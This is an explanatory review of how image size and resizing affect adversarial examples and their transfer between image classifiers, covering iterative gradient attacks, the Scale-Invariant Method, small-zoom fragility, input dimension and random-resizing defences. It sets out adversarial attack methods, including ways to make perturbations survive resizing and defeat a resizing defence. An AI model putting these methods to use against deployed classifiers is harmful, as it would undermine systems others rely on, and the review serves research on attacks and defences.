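# How image size affects adversarial examples and their transfer between image classifiers

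## What do scale, adversarial example and transfer mean?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label. Many such images also fool classifiers that weren't used to make them, which is called transfer. Transfer matters in practice because an attacker can make the image using a freely available network and then send it to a system whose internals are secret. Image size matters because software routinely resizes images before they reach a classifier, and often during an attack as well, and resizing affects the alteration along with the rest of the image.

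### Classifiers, attacks and success rates

An image classifier computes a score for each of K labels from the pixels of an image. A colour image of height H and width W is a list of 3 × H × W numbers, which give the red, green and blue values at each position. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into confidences between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The classifier predicts the label with the highest confidence. Labels are ranked by confidence, so the prediction has rank 1. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with K = 1,000 labels. The classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, or vision transformers, which cut it into square patches and relate the patches to one another.

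The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the pixel values of the clean image x. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change, so |δ| ≤ ε throughout the image. Transfer studies often set ε to 16/255, which is 16 steps on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose beforehand, such as "street sign". *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a study of targeted transfer, describes targeted attacks as much harder because the attacker has to make an unknown network give one particular label.

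The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, with full access to its parameters, and then tries the attacked image on a victim model. Studies differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) uses a strict setting in which the attacker cannot see the victim's parameters or gradients and cannot send it any trial images.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of existing attacks, defines the success rate of an untargeted attack as the share of attacked images that the victim mislabels. The targeted success rate is the share that the victim assigns to the target label. Papers differ in which images they count in the denominator. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts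 only attacked images that fool the surrogate. If P images do, and Q of those also fool the victim, the rate is Q/P. Other papers count every image, or only those that the victim labels correctly without an attack. The choice can change results by whole percentage points. In one of Jiang and Chen's comparisons, the same change of method lowered the success rate on the victim ConvNeXt-B by 16.2 points when they counted all images, and by 19.0 points when they counted only images that ConvNeXt-B labelled correctly before the attack.

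### The basic iterative attack

Most transfer attacks build on one procedure, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method. It starts from the clean image, x₀ = x, with g₀ = 0, and repeats a single update:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Here f is the surrogate, y the true label and L the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's confidence in y falls. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. The momentum term μg carries over the directions of earlier steps (μ is usually 1), which steadies the path when successive gradients point in different directions. The sign function then keeps only the direction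 of change for each pixel value, so each value moves up or down by the same small amount α. The projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from the clean image back to that limit. Implementations also keep the values within the range of valid colours.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label. This takes far more steps. Wang and colleagues use 10 steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks, just enough to reach the budget of 16/255, and 300 steps for targeted ones; Liu and colleagues run 900 steps of 2/255. Over so many steps, a pixel value could move many times the width of the budget, so the projection has to bring it back within the budget much more often.

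The benchmark shows what each part of the update adds. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on a ResNet-50 surrogate, a convolutional network, and tried the results on another convolutional network (VGG-16) and a vision transformer (ViT). The success rates are in per cent:

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
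| Ten steps, no momentum | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

Repeating the step makes the attack almost certain to work on its surrogate, but the attack then transfers worse than a single-step one. Adding momentum raises transfer slightly above the single-step level, though the attack still succeeds much less often on the victims than on the surrogate. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) compares this gap to overfitting in ordinary training. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, the victims to the test data, and the attacked image to the parameters.

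The usual remedy is to apply an input transformation T to the image before computing each gradient, just as people vary the pictures they train a model on. f(T(x)) then replaces f(x) in the formula. Random resizing is a common choice of T.

### What resizing does to pixels

Resizing computes a new grid of pixels from an old one. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of old pixels near the corresponding place. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies a single old pixel, while bilinear interpolation blends up to four, giving more weight to the closer ones. The weights depend on the two grid sizes and the method, and the content of the picture has no influence on them. Resizing is therefore a linear operation R, apart from small errors when software rounds or clips the results:

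$$R(x+\delta)=R(x)+R(\delta)$$

The resized attacked image is the resized clean image plus the resized perturbation, and one can study what happens to δ on its own.

Shrinking an image by averaging pixels weakens fine perturbation patterns more than coarse ones, even when both use the same budget. Suppose someone halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels, and the perturbation is at the full budget, +16 or −16 at every pixel. If the sign is constant within each block, the perturbation keeps its size of 16. If the signs alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, each block contains two of each and the perturbation averages to zero. If the signs are random, the averaged perturbation has a typical size of 8.

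If we shrink the same checkerboard by keeping only every second pixel of every second row, all the surviving pixels have the same sign, so the finest pattern that the grid can hold turns into a uniform brightening or darkening by 16. This is called aliasing, where detail too fine for the new grid reappears as a coarser pattern that was not in the original. Averaging first prevents it. The attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) blurs the image with a 5 × 5 filter, keeps every second row, every second column or both, and resizes the results to the original dimensions before the classifier receives them. On a checkerboard, the weights of this filter cancel exactly. Plain bilinear interpolation offers less protection because it computes each new pixel from only four old ones, which leaves out most of the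 image at a strong reduction unless the software widens the averaging window. A paper that gives only the new size and the word "bilinear" therefore doesn't fully specify how the image was resized.

Aliasing can make a shrunken image look very different from the original. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), a single source image contains three hidden pictures, which appear when nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks it to 64, 96 or 114 pixels a side. The attack writes each hidden picture into the few pixels that the scaling will copy. It differs from an adversarial example and uses no classifier gradient, but it shows how unequally the pixels of a large image can contribute to a small one.

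Enlarging an image drops no pixels. Interpolation fills in values between the old ones, and the pattern of the perturbation grows wider.

Most ImageNet classifiers expect a fixed input size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so a resized image usually needs a further step to fit. The relative scale s is the factor that multiplies height and width. An image with s below 1 can be padded with a blank border, and one with s above 1 can be cropped. Either can instead be resized again to the original dimensions, but this does not recover lost detail. Descriptions of the same technique can differ in these steps. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, describe the widely used Diverse Input transformation as enlarging the image and padding it to a still larger canvas, while Jiang and Chen describe it as shrinking the image and padding it back to its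 original size. The object fills less of the frame in both versions, but it covers more pixels than before in Peng's and fewer in Jiang and Chen's.

### Why networks are not indifferent to size

An image's size in pixels matters because each unit in a convolutional network receives input only from a region of fixed pixel size, called its receptive field. The receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer of 3 × 3 filters, 5 after two layers and 7 after three. A pattern 6 pixels wide fits inside the 7-pixel field. Doubling the image's width and height makes the pattern 12 pixels wide, so the same unit receives only part of it.

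A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so moving an object mostly just moves the response. Its design has no similar way to handle a change in size, and neither does that of a vision transformer. A common transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and learns a separate code for each position. When the image doubles in width and height, an object that filled one patch spreads over four or more. The transformer can relate distant patches from the first layer, so its receptive field is in principle the whole image, but its patches stay the same size when the object grows.

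Any tolerance these networks have for changes in object size must come largely from training. Liu and colleagues point to the random resized crop, a standard training step that cuts a random part out of each picture and resizes it to the network's input size, so the network trains on the same kinds of object at many sizes under the same label. This tolerance is a matter of degree and does not necessarily extend to perturbations. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives an early example with DeepLab v2, a network that labels every pixel of an image. One attack computed at half size left the network with 37.3% of its score on clean images when it ran at half size and 93.6% when it ran at full size.

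### Three meanings of "scale"

Papers use "scale" for image size, pixel intensity and the strength of a perturbation. Changing each of these has a quite different effect on an attacked image x + δ. Here R stands for resizing and c for a constant.

| What "scale" refers to | Attacked image afterwards | Height and width |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | R(x) + R(δ) | multiplied by s |
| Pixel intensity | cx + cδ | unchanged |
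| Perturbation strength | x + cδ | unchanged |

Intensity scaling dims or brightens the picture and the perturbation together, so their ratio stays the same. Changing the perturbation's strength changes that ratio. Resizing can preserve the ratio or erase the perturbation, depending on the perturbation's pattern.

Authors rarely say which sense of "scale" they mean. One list of settings in Liu and colleagues' appendix gives a "relative scale" of 1.02 to 2.1 for a resizing method and, for another method, a "noise scale" of 0.2 to 2.0 that sets the strength of random noise. The label "scale-invariant attack" is even more confusing. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022), it means an attack unaffected by multiplying the classifier's scores by a constant. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*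 (2025), the scale is the output size of a program that enlarges images.

### The Scale-Invariant Method and its misreading

The best-known attack with the word in its name is the Scale-Invariant Method of Lin and colleagues. At each step the attacker makes several copies of the current image,

$$S_i(x)=x/2^i,$$

computes the gradient of the loss on each copy and averages the gradients. With the authors' setting of five copies, a pixel value of 160 becomes 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10. The height and width never change. This is intensity scaling.

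If a transformation barely changes a network's loss, then the transformation followed by the network behaves like another working classifier. An attacker with one surrogate can therefore get the benefit of attacking several without training more. To test whether the loss stays stable, Lin and colleagues multiplied 1,000 ImageNet images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1 and fed them to four convolutional networks (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101). The average loss was stable for factors from 0.1 to 1.3, and they concluded that the networks have a "scale-invariant property" in that range.

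The test supports a modest claim. It used clean images, and an average over 1,000 of them can stay level while individual predictions change. The fifth copy in the attack also has a factor of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below the tested range. This matters because *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method* (2023) sets a lower bound on the factor to avoid "nearly black images".

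Several later authors interpret the method correctly. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, write that scaling an image in this way "changes its intensity uniformly on all the pixels". *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) lists division by powers of two and random resizing as separate operations, each with its own formula. *Improving Adversarial Transferability by Stable Diffusion* (2023) summarizes a later method that treats the copies as points on a straight line, which fits fading but would make little sense for resizing.

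Gu and colleagues mix the two senses of "scale". They reproduce the formula x/2^i and remark that it "scales the pixels", but they also write that Lin and colleagues found "downscaling the input image" to preserve the loss. They then contrast the method with random resizing, saying that it covers different scales at once while random resizing applies a single resizing per step. A reader who skipped the formula would think both methods change image size.

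Some research on models that combine images and text uses the property to justify resizing. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) resizes each image to several sizes and bases this on "the scale-invariant property of deep learning models", a phrase that also appears in Lin and colleagues' abstract. *MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) enlarges an image and slides a cropping window across it, and cites Lin and colleagues for the invariance that is supposed to support this. The attack may still work for other reasons, but Lin and colleagues varied the intensity of the pixels, so their curves are no evidence either way on how a classifier responds when an image grows or shrinks.

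## What does resizing do to a classifier's predictions, with and without an attack?

Classifiers lose accuracy gradually as clean photographs grow or shrink. Predictions on attacked images are far more sensitive to resizing. A zoom of 0.2% can restore the correct label, unless the attacker designed the perturbation to withstand changes in size.

### Clean images

Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested six well-known convolutional networks on enlarged photographs. They took 50 images from each ImageNet category, cut between 6 and 60 pixels from the height and width of each, and enlarged the remainder to the original dimensions by bilinear interpolation. If a photograph is 224 pixels wide, cutting 60 pixels leaves 164, and the objects in it end up 224/164, or about 1.37, times their old size. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

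| Network | No cut | 6 pixels | 30 pixels | 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.83 | 84.60 | 81.61 | 74.97 |
| VGG19 | 82.51 | 81.08 | 77.55 | 69.46 |
| DenseNet | 82.14 | 80.91 | 78.54 | 72.31 |
| MobileNet | 80.70 | 79.39 | 76.71 | 69.75 |
| GoogleNet | 75.87 | 75.04 | 72.69 | 66.33 |
| AlexNet | 71.59 | 70.51 | 67.09 | 58.62 |

Every network lost accuracy with each reduction in image size, and the largest reduction lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 13.1 percentage points. The paper's figure of 88.33% for ResNet at 18 pixels, which seems to break this pattern, must be a misprint, because a second table gives 83.33% for the same test.

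These figures probably overstate the effect of size, because the cut also removes the border of the picture. On a 224-pixel image, the largest cut removes 46% of the area and sometimes part of the object. The starting accuracies are also unusually high. AlexNet starts at 71.59% but normally scores about 57% on ImageNet's validation images, so the sample may have included pictures the networks had trained on.

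Vision transformers can lose much more accuracy when the input grows. In Hu and Shi's test, the network always received images of the same dimensions, but Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, gave 11 vision transformers increasingly large inputs, up to four times the height and width they were built for. DeiT-S, a small transformer, correctly labels 79.9% of ImageNet's validation images at its training size of 224 pixels, but only 41.2% at 896 pixels.

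Part of the reason may be how a transformer combines its patches. It takes weighted averages over all of them, and the weights, called attention, come from a softmax of the patches' scores and add up to 1. At 896 pixels, 16 times as many patches share that total. Suppose one patch has half the weight and 195 others, with equal scores, share the rest. With 16 times as many others and the same scores, the first patch's weight falls from 50% to 1/17, or about 6%.

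Bruce's remedy multiplies every score by ln N / ln N₀ before the softmax, where N₀ is the number of patches in training and N is the number after resizing (both counts include a few extra tokens that aren't patches). In the example, the factor is about 1.52, which brings the patch back to almost exactly half the weight. The remedy raised the accuracy of all 11 transformers on photographs resized to 16 times the patches, by between 0.6 and 18.8 points. It typically recovered about a third of the loss, and no network returned to its original accuracy. Bruce points out that spreading attention needn't do harm. If enlargement simply makes 16 copies of every patch, each region of the picture keeps the same total weight. It is therefore still partly unclear why the remedy works.

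Enlarging test images slightly can even improve accuracy. Bruce cites earlier work in which networks were more accurate on images slightly larger than their training size, because training crops make objects look larger than they do in test images.

Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, measured the effect of shrinking on 20 ImageNet classifiers, mostly convolutional networks. The measure is the smallest relative scale at which a network keeps a preset share of its full-size accuracy, so a lower value means more tolerance. More accurate networks tolerated smaller images (the correlation was −0.89), and the fitted line was

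$$S_c = 1.639 - 1.282\,A,$$

where A is the accuracy at full size. For a network with 70% accuracy this gives a relative scale of 0.74, and for one with 80% it gives 0.61. The number of parameters added almost nothing once the accuracy was known, and neither did the family of network to any statistically reliable degree. The sample is small, and the correlation doesn't tell us whether the same training choices improve both accuracy and tolerance.

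Swin-T, a vision transformer, needs a relative scale 0.057 higher than the line predicts, which makes it less tolerant than expected by the paper's own definition. However, Kirupakaran lists it as more tolerant when comparing individual networks.

Average accuracy doesn't show how confidence shifts between labels. Peng and colleagues tracked ResNet-50's confidences on one picture, labelled "vase", across a range of sizes. Enlarging the picture greatly reduced confidence in the leading label. At small sizes, the confidences fluctuated more as the scale changed. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the image and the network's fixed receptive field. They add that a label may gain confidence even when the picture contains no such object, because part of the picture acts as a cue. This is a single picture chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often photographs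 behave this way.

### Attacked images under a small zoom

*Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a short demonstration published by OpenAI that July, showed that a very small enlargement can undo an ordinary attack. A perturbation made Inception-v3 label a picture of a cat "desktop computer", but when the picture was enlarged by a factor of 1.002, the model ranked "tabby cat" above the false label. Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, so this enlargement about the centre moves the edges by only about 0.3 of a pixel.

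On the same page, Athalye showed that an attacker can prevent this by computing the perturbation to work on many randomly rescaled versions of the picture. The new picture fooled the network at every size in the chosen range, even when only the pixels of the cat were perturbed. Athalye also added random rotations, shifts, noise and brightness changes to the procedure, and the resulting image withstood those too. The first cat picture was therefore fragile because of how its perturbation was computed, and adversarial examples in general need not be.

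The demonstration used one picture, but *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues, 2019) measured the difference on 1,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, with the aim of detecting attacks. The classifier was a ResNet-34 that sorted ImageNet pictures into 15 classes suited to a maritime setting, such as lighthouse, submarine and container ship. The attack was a single gradient-sign step with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. For each image, they recorded the predicted label, shrank the image, and measured how much the classifier's confidence in that label changed.

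One "unit" of shrinking changed the confidence by an average of 1.36 percentage points for clean images and 31.41 points for attacked ones, though the paper's table gives 1.316 for clean images. The size of a unit is less clear. The paper describes 60 steps of 0.05, starting from a scale of 1, but subtracting 0.05 sixty times would make the scale negative. The 0.05 is probably added to the number by which the height and width are divided, which would fit the paper's remark that the twentieth step corresponds to 2.0. One unit would then mean a relative scale of 1/1.05, or about 0.95, and the last step would shrink the image to a quarter of its original height and width.

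Despite the difference in averages, the results for attacked and clean images overlapped somewhat. Predictions for a quarter of the attacked images moved by less than 6.6 points, while those for one clean image moved by 12.1. Mekala and colleagues therefore checked each image at all 60 steps and flagged it if any change was unusually large for a clean image. On 2,000 new images, this flagged 85.3% of the attacked ones and none of the clean ones.

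The training data and the weakness of the attack may both have affected the gap. The classifier was trained on data that included randomly transformed pictures, which should have made it more stable on clean images. The attack lowered accuracy by only about 49.5% even at five times the budget. Unless Mekala and colleagues left out failed attacks, many of the 1,000 attacked images may therefore still have been classified correctly. Their figure measures how unstable the confidence was, not the share of attacks that shrinking undid.

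### Crossing the attack's size with the network's

In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr computed attacks at three image sizes and tested each attack at all three. They used segmentation networks, which label every pixel, so they measured the effect on intersection over union (IoU) rather than the success rates that classifier studies report. IoU, the usual score for segmentation, is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The IoU ratio is the IoU on attacked images as a percentage of the IoU on clean ones, so a low ratio means the attack did a lot of damage.

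The network was DeepLab v2 with a ResNet at its core, the pictures came from the Pascal VOC collection, and the budget was 8/255. In each cell below, the first number is for a single-step attack and the second for an iterative attack aimed at the least likely label:

| Size at which the network ran | Attack made at 50% | Attack made at 75% | Attack made at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.3 / 18.0 | 70.5 / 92.0 | 84.8 / 96.9 |
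| 75% | 85.5 / 99.5 | 39.7 / 17.9 | 62.2 / 89.9 |
| 100% | 93.6 / 100.0 | 57.9 / 79.0 | 37.7 / 15.5 |

The half-size attack mentioned earlier, which left the full-size network with a ratio of 93.6, was a single-step attack. The same attack made at full size left a ratio of 37.7. The iterative attack was stronger when the network used the image size the attack was made for, but it also depended more on that match. When made at half size, it did no measurable damage to the full-size network. Repeated steps also reduced transfer in the classifier benchmark described earlier.

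An iterative attack computed on all three sizes together left ratios of 20.0, 20.4 and 16.8 at those sizes, nearly as low as the attacks made for each size. Combining sizes helped much less against FCN8, another segmentation network, where the attack left a ratio of 78.5, compared with 84.9 for the attack made only at full size and 15.2 for an attack computed on FCN8 itself.

Arnab, Miksik and Torr also tested four changes that don't affect image size: JPEG compression, blurring, random colour shifts and greyscale conversion. All four substantially weakened the iterative attack while barely affecting clean images. The colour changes don't move or blend any pixels, so resizing is only one of several ways to disturb a perturbation. As in Athalye's demonstration, the attack recovered most of its effect when it accounted for the change. When it averaged its gradients over ten random versions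 of each change, the colour and greyscale changes gave no protection, and compression and blurring gave very little.

### Why such small changes matter

When a strong reduction averages neighbouring pixels, a row that alternates between +e and −e cancels out, like the checkerboard described earlier, while a row of constant +e keeps its strength. A tiny zoom does much less averaging. Under bilinear interpolation, a new pixel that falls a fraction t of the way from a value of +e to a value of −e becomes

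$$(1-t)\,e + t\,(-e) = (1-2t)\,e.$$

With a zoom of 1.002 on a 299-pixel image, t rises from 0 at the centre to about 0.3 at the edges. The alternating row keeps its full strength at the centre and 40% at the edges, or about 70% on average. A checkerboard is the worst case because it alternates in both directions, but it still keeps about half its strength. Patterns several pixels wide keep nearly all of theirs. This loss alone might defeat an attack that only just produced the wrong label, but it should not defeat a stronger one.

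The rest of the explanation is that the perturbation no longer lines up with the network. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the loss is roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i ,$$

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel value i. The attacker gives each δᵢ the same sign as gᵢ, so every term is positive and the tiny effects add up. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all the gradients had the same size g, the terms would add up to 150,528 × εg. If the perturbation then moved so far that its signs matched the gradient only by chance, most terms would cancel, and the sum would typically be around √150,528, or 388, times εg. The perturbation would be just as strong, pixel for pixel, with almost none of its effect. This is an extreme case, because neighbouring gradients often have the same sign and a small shift spoils only some of the matches.

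The gradient depends on the exact position of a pixel because networks process the image on fixed grids. Many convolutional networks shrink their internal maps by keeping only every second position. From the row +e, −e, +e, −e, they keep +e, +e. If the row first moves by one pixel, they keep the opposite pattern, −e, −e, even though the shift erased nothing. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, cites earlier work by Zhang that connects sensitivity to shifts with this kind of aliasing. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches at fixed borders, so a pattern shifted across a border ends up in a different patch.

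Resizing shifts different parts of the image by different amounts. At a relative scale of 0.95, the centre of a 224-pixel image stays in place while the edges move inwards by about 5.6 pixels, so no single shift of the network's grid could realign it with the whole image.

Two results fit this account. Mekala and colleagues shifted their images horizontally and vertically without shrinking them, apparently by 5% of the width and height in the first step. This leaves the fine detail of the perturbation largely intact, yet confidence moved by 37.25 points on attacked images and by 2.33 on clean ones, a wider gap than for shrinking. The segmentation results also fit if the half-size perturbations had to be enlarged for the full-size network, because enlarging averages away very little and those attacks were the weakest at full size. Neither experiment cleanly separates the two causes. Doing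 so would require blurring the perturbation as much as a given zoom does, leaving it in place, and comparing the damage.

### Do more pixels make an attack easier?

A larger image also gives the attacker more values to change. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argue in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that this makes standard networks easier to attack when the budget per pixel, ε, stays the same. If the image has d input values, shifting each by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the d absolute gradients. Whether that rise gets larger with d depends on how fast the individual gradients shrink.

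They shrink too slowly. Before training, standard practice gives each unit random weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. A unit connected to all d inputs then has weights, and therefore gradients, of typical size 1/√d. The combined effect of the attack is

$$\epsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

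Doubling an image's height and width multiplies d by four and the effect of the attack by two.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for deep networks, including convolutional ones, under several assumptions. The weights must average zero, have the standard variance, and be uncorrelated within a unit and independent between layers. Each unit must pass on positive signals and block negative ones, and the units must block half of the signals regardless of the weights. Every input must reach the output through the same pattern of connections. Untrained networks of the usual design nearly satisfy these assumptions. Training breaks the ones about the weights, and the theorems don't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, whose extra connections skip layers.

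The evidence for trained networks is therefore experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying pixels, then trained separate networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The sum of the gradients still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to attack, but their accuracy on clean images stayed the same.

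Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information. A network could average each block of copies back into one pixel and be no more vulnerable than at 32 pixels, so the extra vulnerability must have come from the weights the networks had learned. Training on attacked images reduced the growth in vulnerability and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy on clean images had begun to fall.

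The argument is about networks trained at different sizes, so it is no reason to expect that enlarging an already attacked image will strengthen the attack on a given network. The experiments with zooms and shifts suggest that enlarging the image will usually weaken the attack.

Other researchers attribute vulnerability more to the images than to the network. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved that every classifier has adversarial examples if no class is too densely concentrated in any region of the space of possible images. They also constructed a class of images with no fundamental link between dimension and robustness, and concluded that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data rather than the number of dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs don't meet the density condition, because neighbouring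 pixels become more alike as resolution rises, and real images fill a shrinking part of the space.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this objection on pictures of seeds, food and computer-generated scenes. They estimated the volume that each class occupies at sizes from 32 to 96 pixels and found that it shrank at least exponentially with the number of input values. When they put their estimates into the formula of Shafahi and colleagues, the guaranteed minimum probability of an adversarial example was negative, so the theorem provides no guarantee for such images.

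The attacks nevertheless became easier as the images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, each at a single size of 64, 128, 256 or 400 pixels, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attacker needed for a 90% success rate. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell by a factor of about 6 on the food pictures and more than 20 on the generated ones between 64 and 400 pixels. Targeted attacks needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but the difference shrank at larger sizes. The attacker always had full access to the target network, so these results don't measure transfer.

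The results don't follow the square-root rule closely. Going from 64 to 400 pixels multiplies √d by 6.25, so the squared change an attacker needs should fall by a factor of about 39 (6.25²). For ResNet-50 without any defence, it fell by a factor of about 8 on the food pictures and about 130 on the generated ones. The task with the generated pictures was to tell which program had made them, and the clues may lie in fine traces that exist only at high resolution and are easy to disturb. Image content therefore probably matters as well as pixel count.

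Very small images may not follow the trend. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that, on three datasets of small digits and photographs, robustness generally fell as the input grew, but was also poor at the smallest sizes under all attacks except one.

Whether the network or the attacker gains dimensions also matters. One of the networks in the 2026 study uses CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, and first resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels. Although its input size stayed fixed, the squared change needed to fool it fell by a factor of 6.5 as the food pictures got larger. An attacker working on a 64 × 64 picture can choose 12,288 values, which the resizing then stretches over the network's 150,528 inputs. Larger pictures give the attacker finer control over those inputs, but they are also sharper, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's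 added dimensions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes a more direct approach, which keeps the input size fixed and varies the number of dimensions in which the attacker may change the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the design of the networks or the geometry of the images explains the trend they found.

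## Does resizing the input protect a classifier?

Random resizing protects a classifier well against attacks computed at a single image size, but much less against attacks computed over many sizes. The resizing step can also introduce a new vulnerability.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, used the fragility of attacked images to build a defence that adds two random steps before an existing network and needs no retraining. For a network that normally takes 299 × 299 pixels, the first step enlarges the image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side. The second step places the enlarged image at a random position on a blank canvas of 331 × 331 pixels, which the network then classifies. The two steps allow 12,528 combinations of size and position ("patterns" in the paper).

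The test images were 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four convolutional networks all labelled correctly. With the random steps added, the networks still labelled 97.3% to 99.3% of the clean photographs correctly, so the defence reduces accuracy only slightly.

Xie and colleagues tried a single gradient-sign step and two iterative attacks. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The Carlini–Wagner attack also keeps the perturbation small, but uses a more elaborate loss. They gave the attacker three levels of knowledge. An unaware attacker computed the perturbation on the plain network. A better-informed one used a single fixed pattern, with the unresized image in the middle of the canvas. The strongest used 21 patterns at once, made from five sizes and up to five positions for each. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3 on the attacked images, in per cent:

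| Attack | No defence | Defence, unaware attacker | Defence, attacker using one pattern | Defence, attacker using 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, 10/255 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

The last column comes from 500 of the photographs, because the attack on 21 patterns takes much more computation.

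When the attacker didn't know about the defence, resizing undid almost every iterative attack but less than a third of the successful single-step ones. Knowing about the defence didn't help an attacker who used only one pattern. With 21 patterns, the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from about 3% to 37%, and the single-step attack did as much damage as it had without the defence. The perturbations that Xie and colleagues computed on 21 patterns often worked on patterns they hadn't used, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to attack all 12,528. They argue that doing so is computationally impossible.

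The DeepFool results also overstate how well the defence works. DeepFool stops close to the point where the label changes, so almost any disturbance can restore the original label. In the paper's appendix, random changes in brightness raised Inception-v3's accuracy from 0 to 79.4% on DeepFool images, but only to 34.5% on Carlini–Wagner images.

To test how little resizing is enough, Xie and colleagues computed attacks on 330 × 330 images and then enlarged the attacked images to 331 × 331, a relative scale of 1.003, close to the zoom in Athalye's demonstration. The iterative attacks had reduced the four networks' accuracy to between 1.0% and 2.6%, and the enlargement restored it to between 94.8% and 99.6%. Resizing helped much less against single-step attacks, raising Inception-v3's accuracy at 10/255 only from 36.4% to 51.0%.

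A companion test shifted the images without resizing them. An image of 330 × 330 pixels fits on a canvas of 331 × 331 in four positions. The attacker used three, and the defence used the fourth. Inception-v3 then labelled 97.2% of the DeepFool images and 70.2% of the Carlini–Wagner images correctly. The shift leaves every value of the perturbation intact, so losing alignment with the network's grid, as described earlier, can defeat an attack even when no pixels are blended.

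Xie and colleagues also entered the defence in the NIPS 2017 challenge, using a network trained on attacked images and averaging its predictions over 30 patterns. It came second of 107 defences with a score of 0.924, while the same kind of training without the random steps scored 0.773. However, every defence faced the same attacked images, so the score doesn't measure protection against an attacker who has prepared specifically for this defence.

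### Averaging the attack over sizes

An attack computed at one image size follows the gradient at that size and isn't optimized for any other. Suppose that raising one pixel value slightly would raise the loss by 3 units at the original size but lower it by 2 units at each of two other sizes. The single-size attack would raise the value, but an attack that maximizes the total loss across all three sizes would lower it, because raising it would change the total by 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

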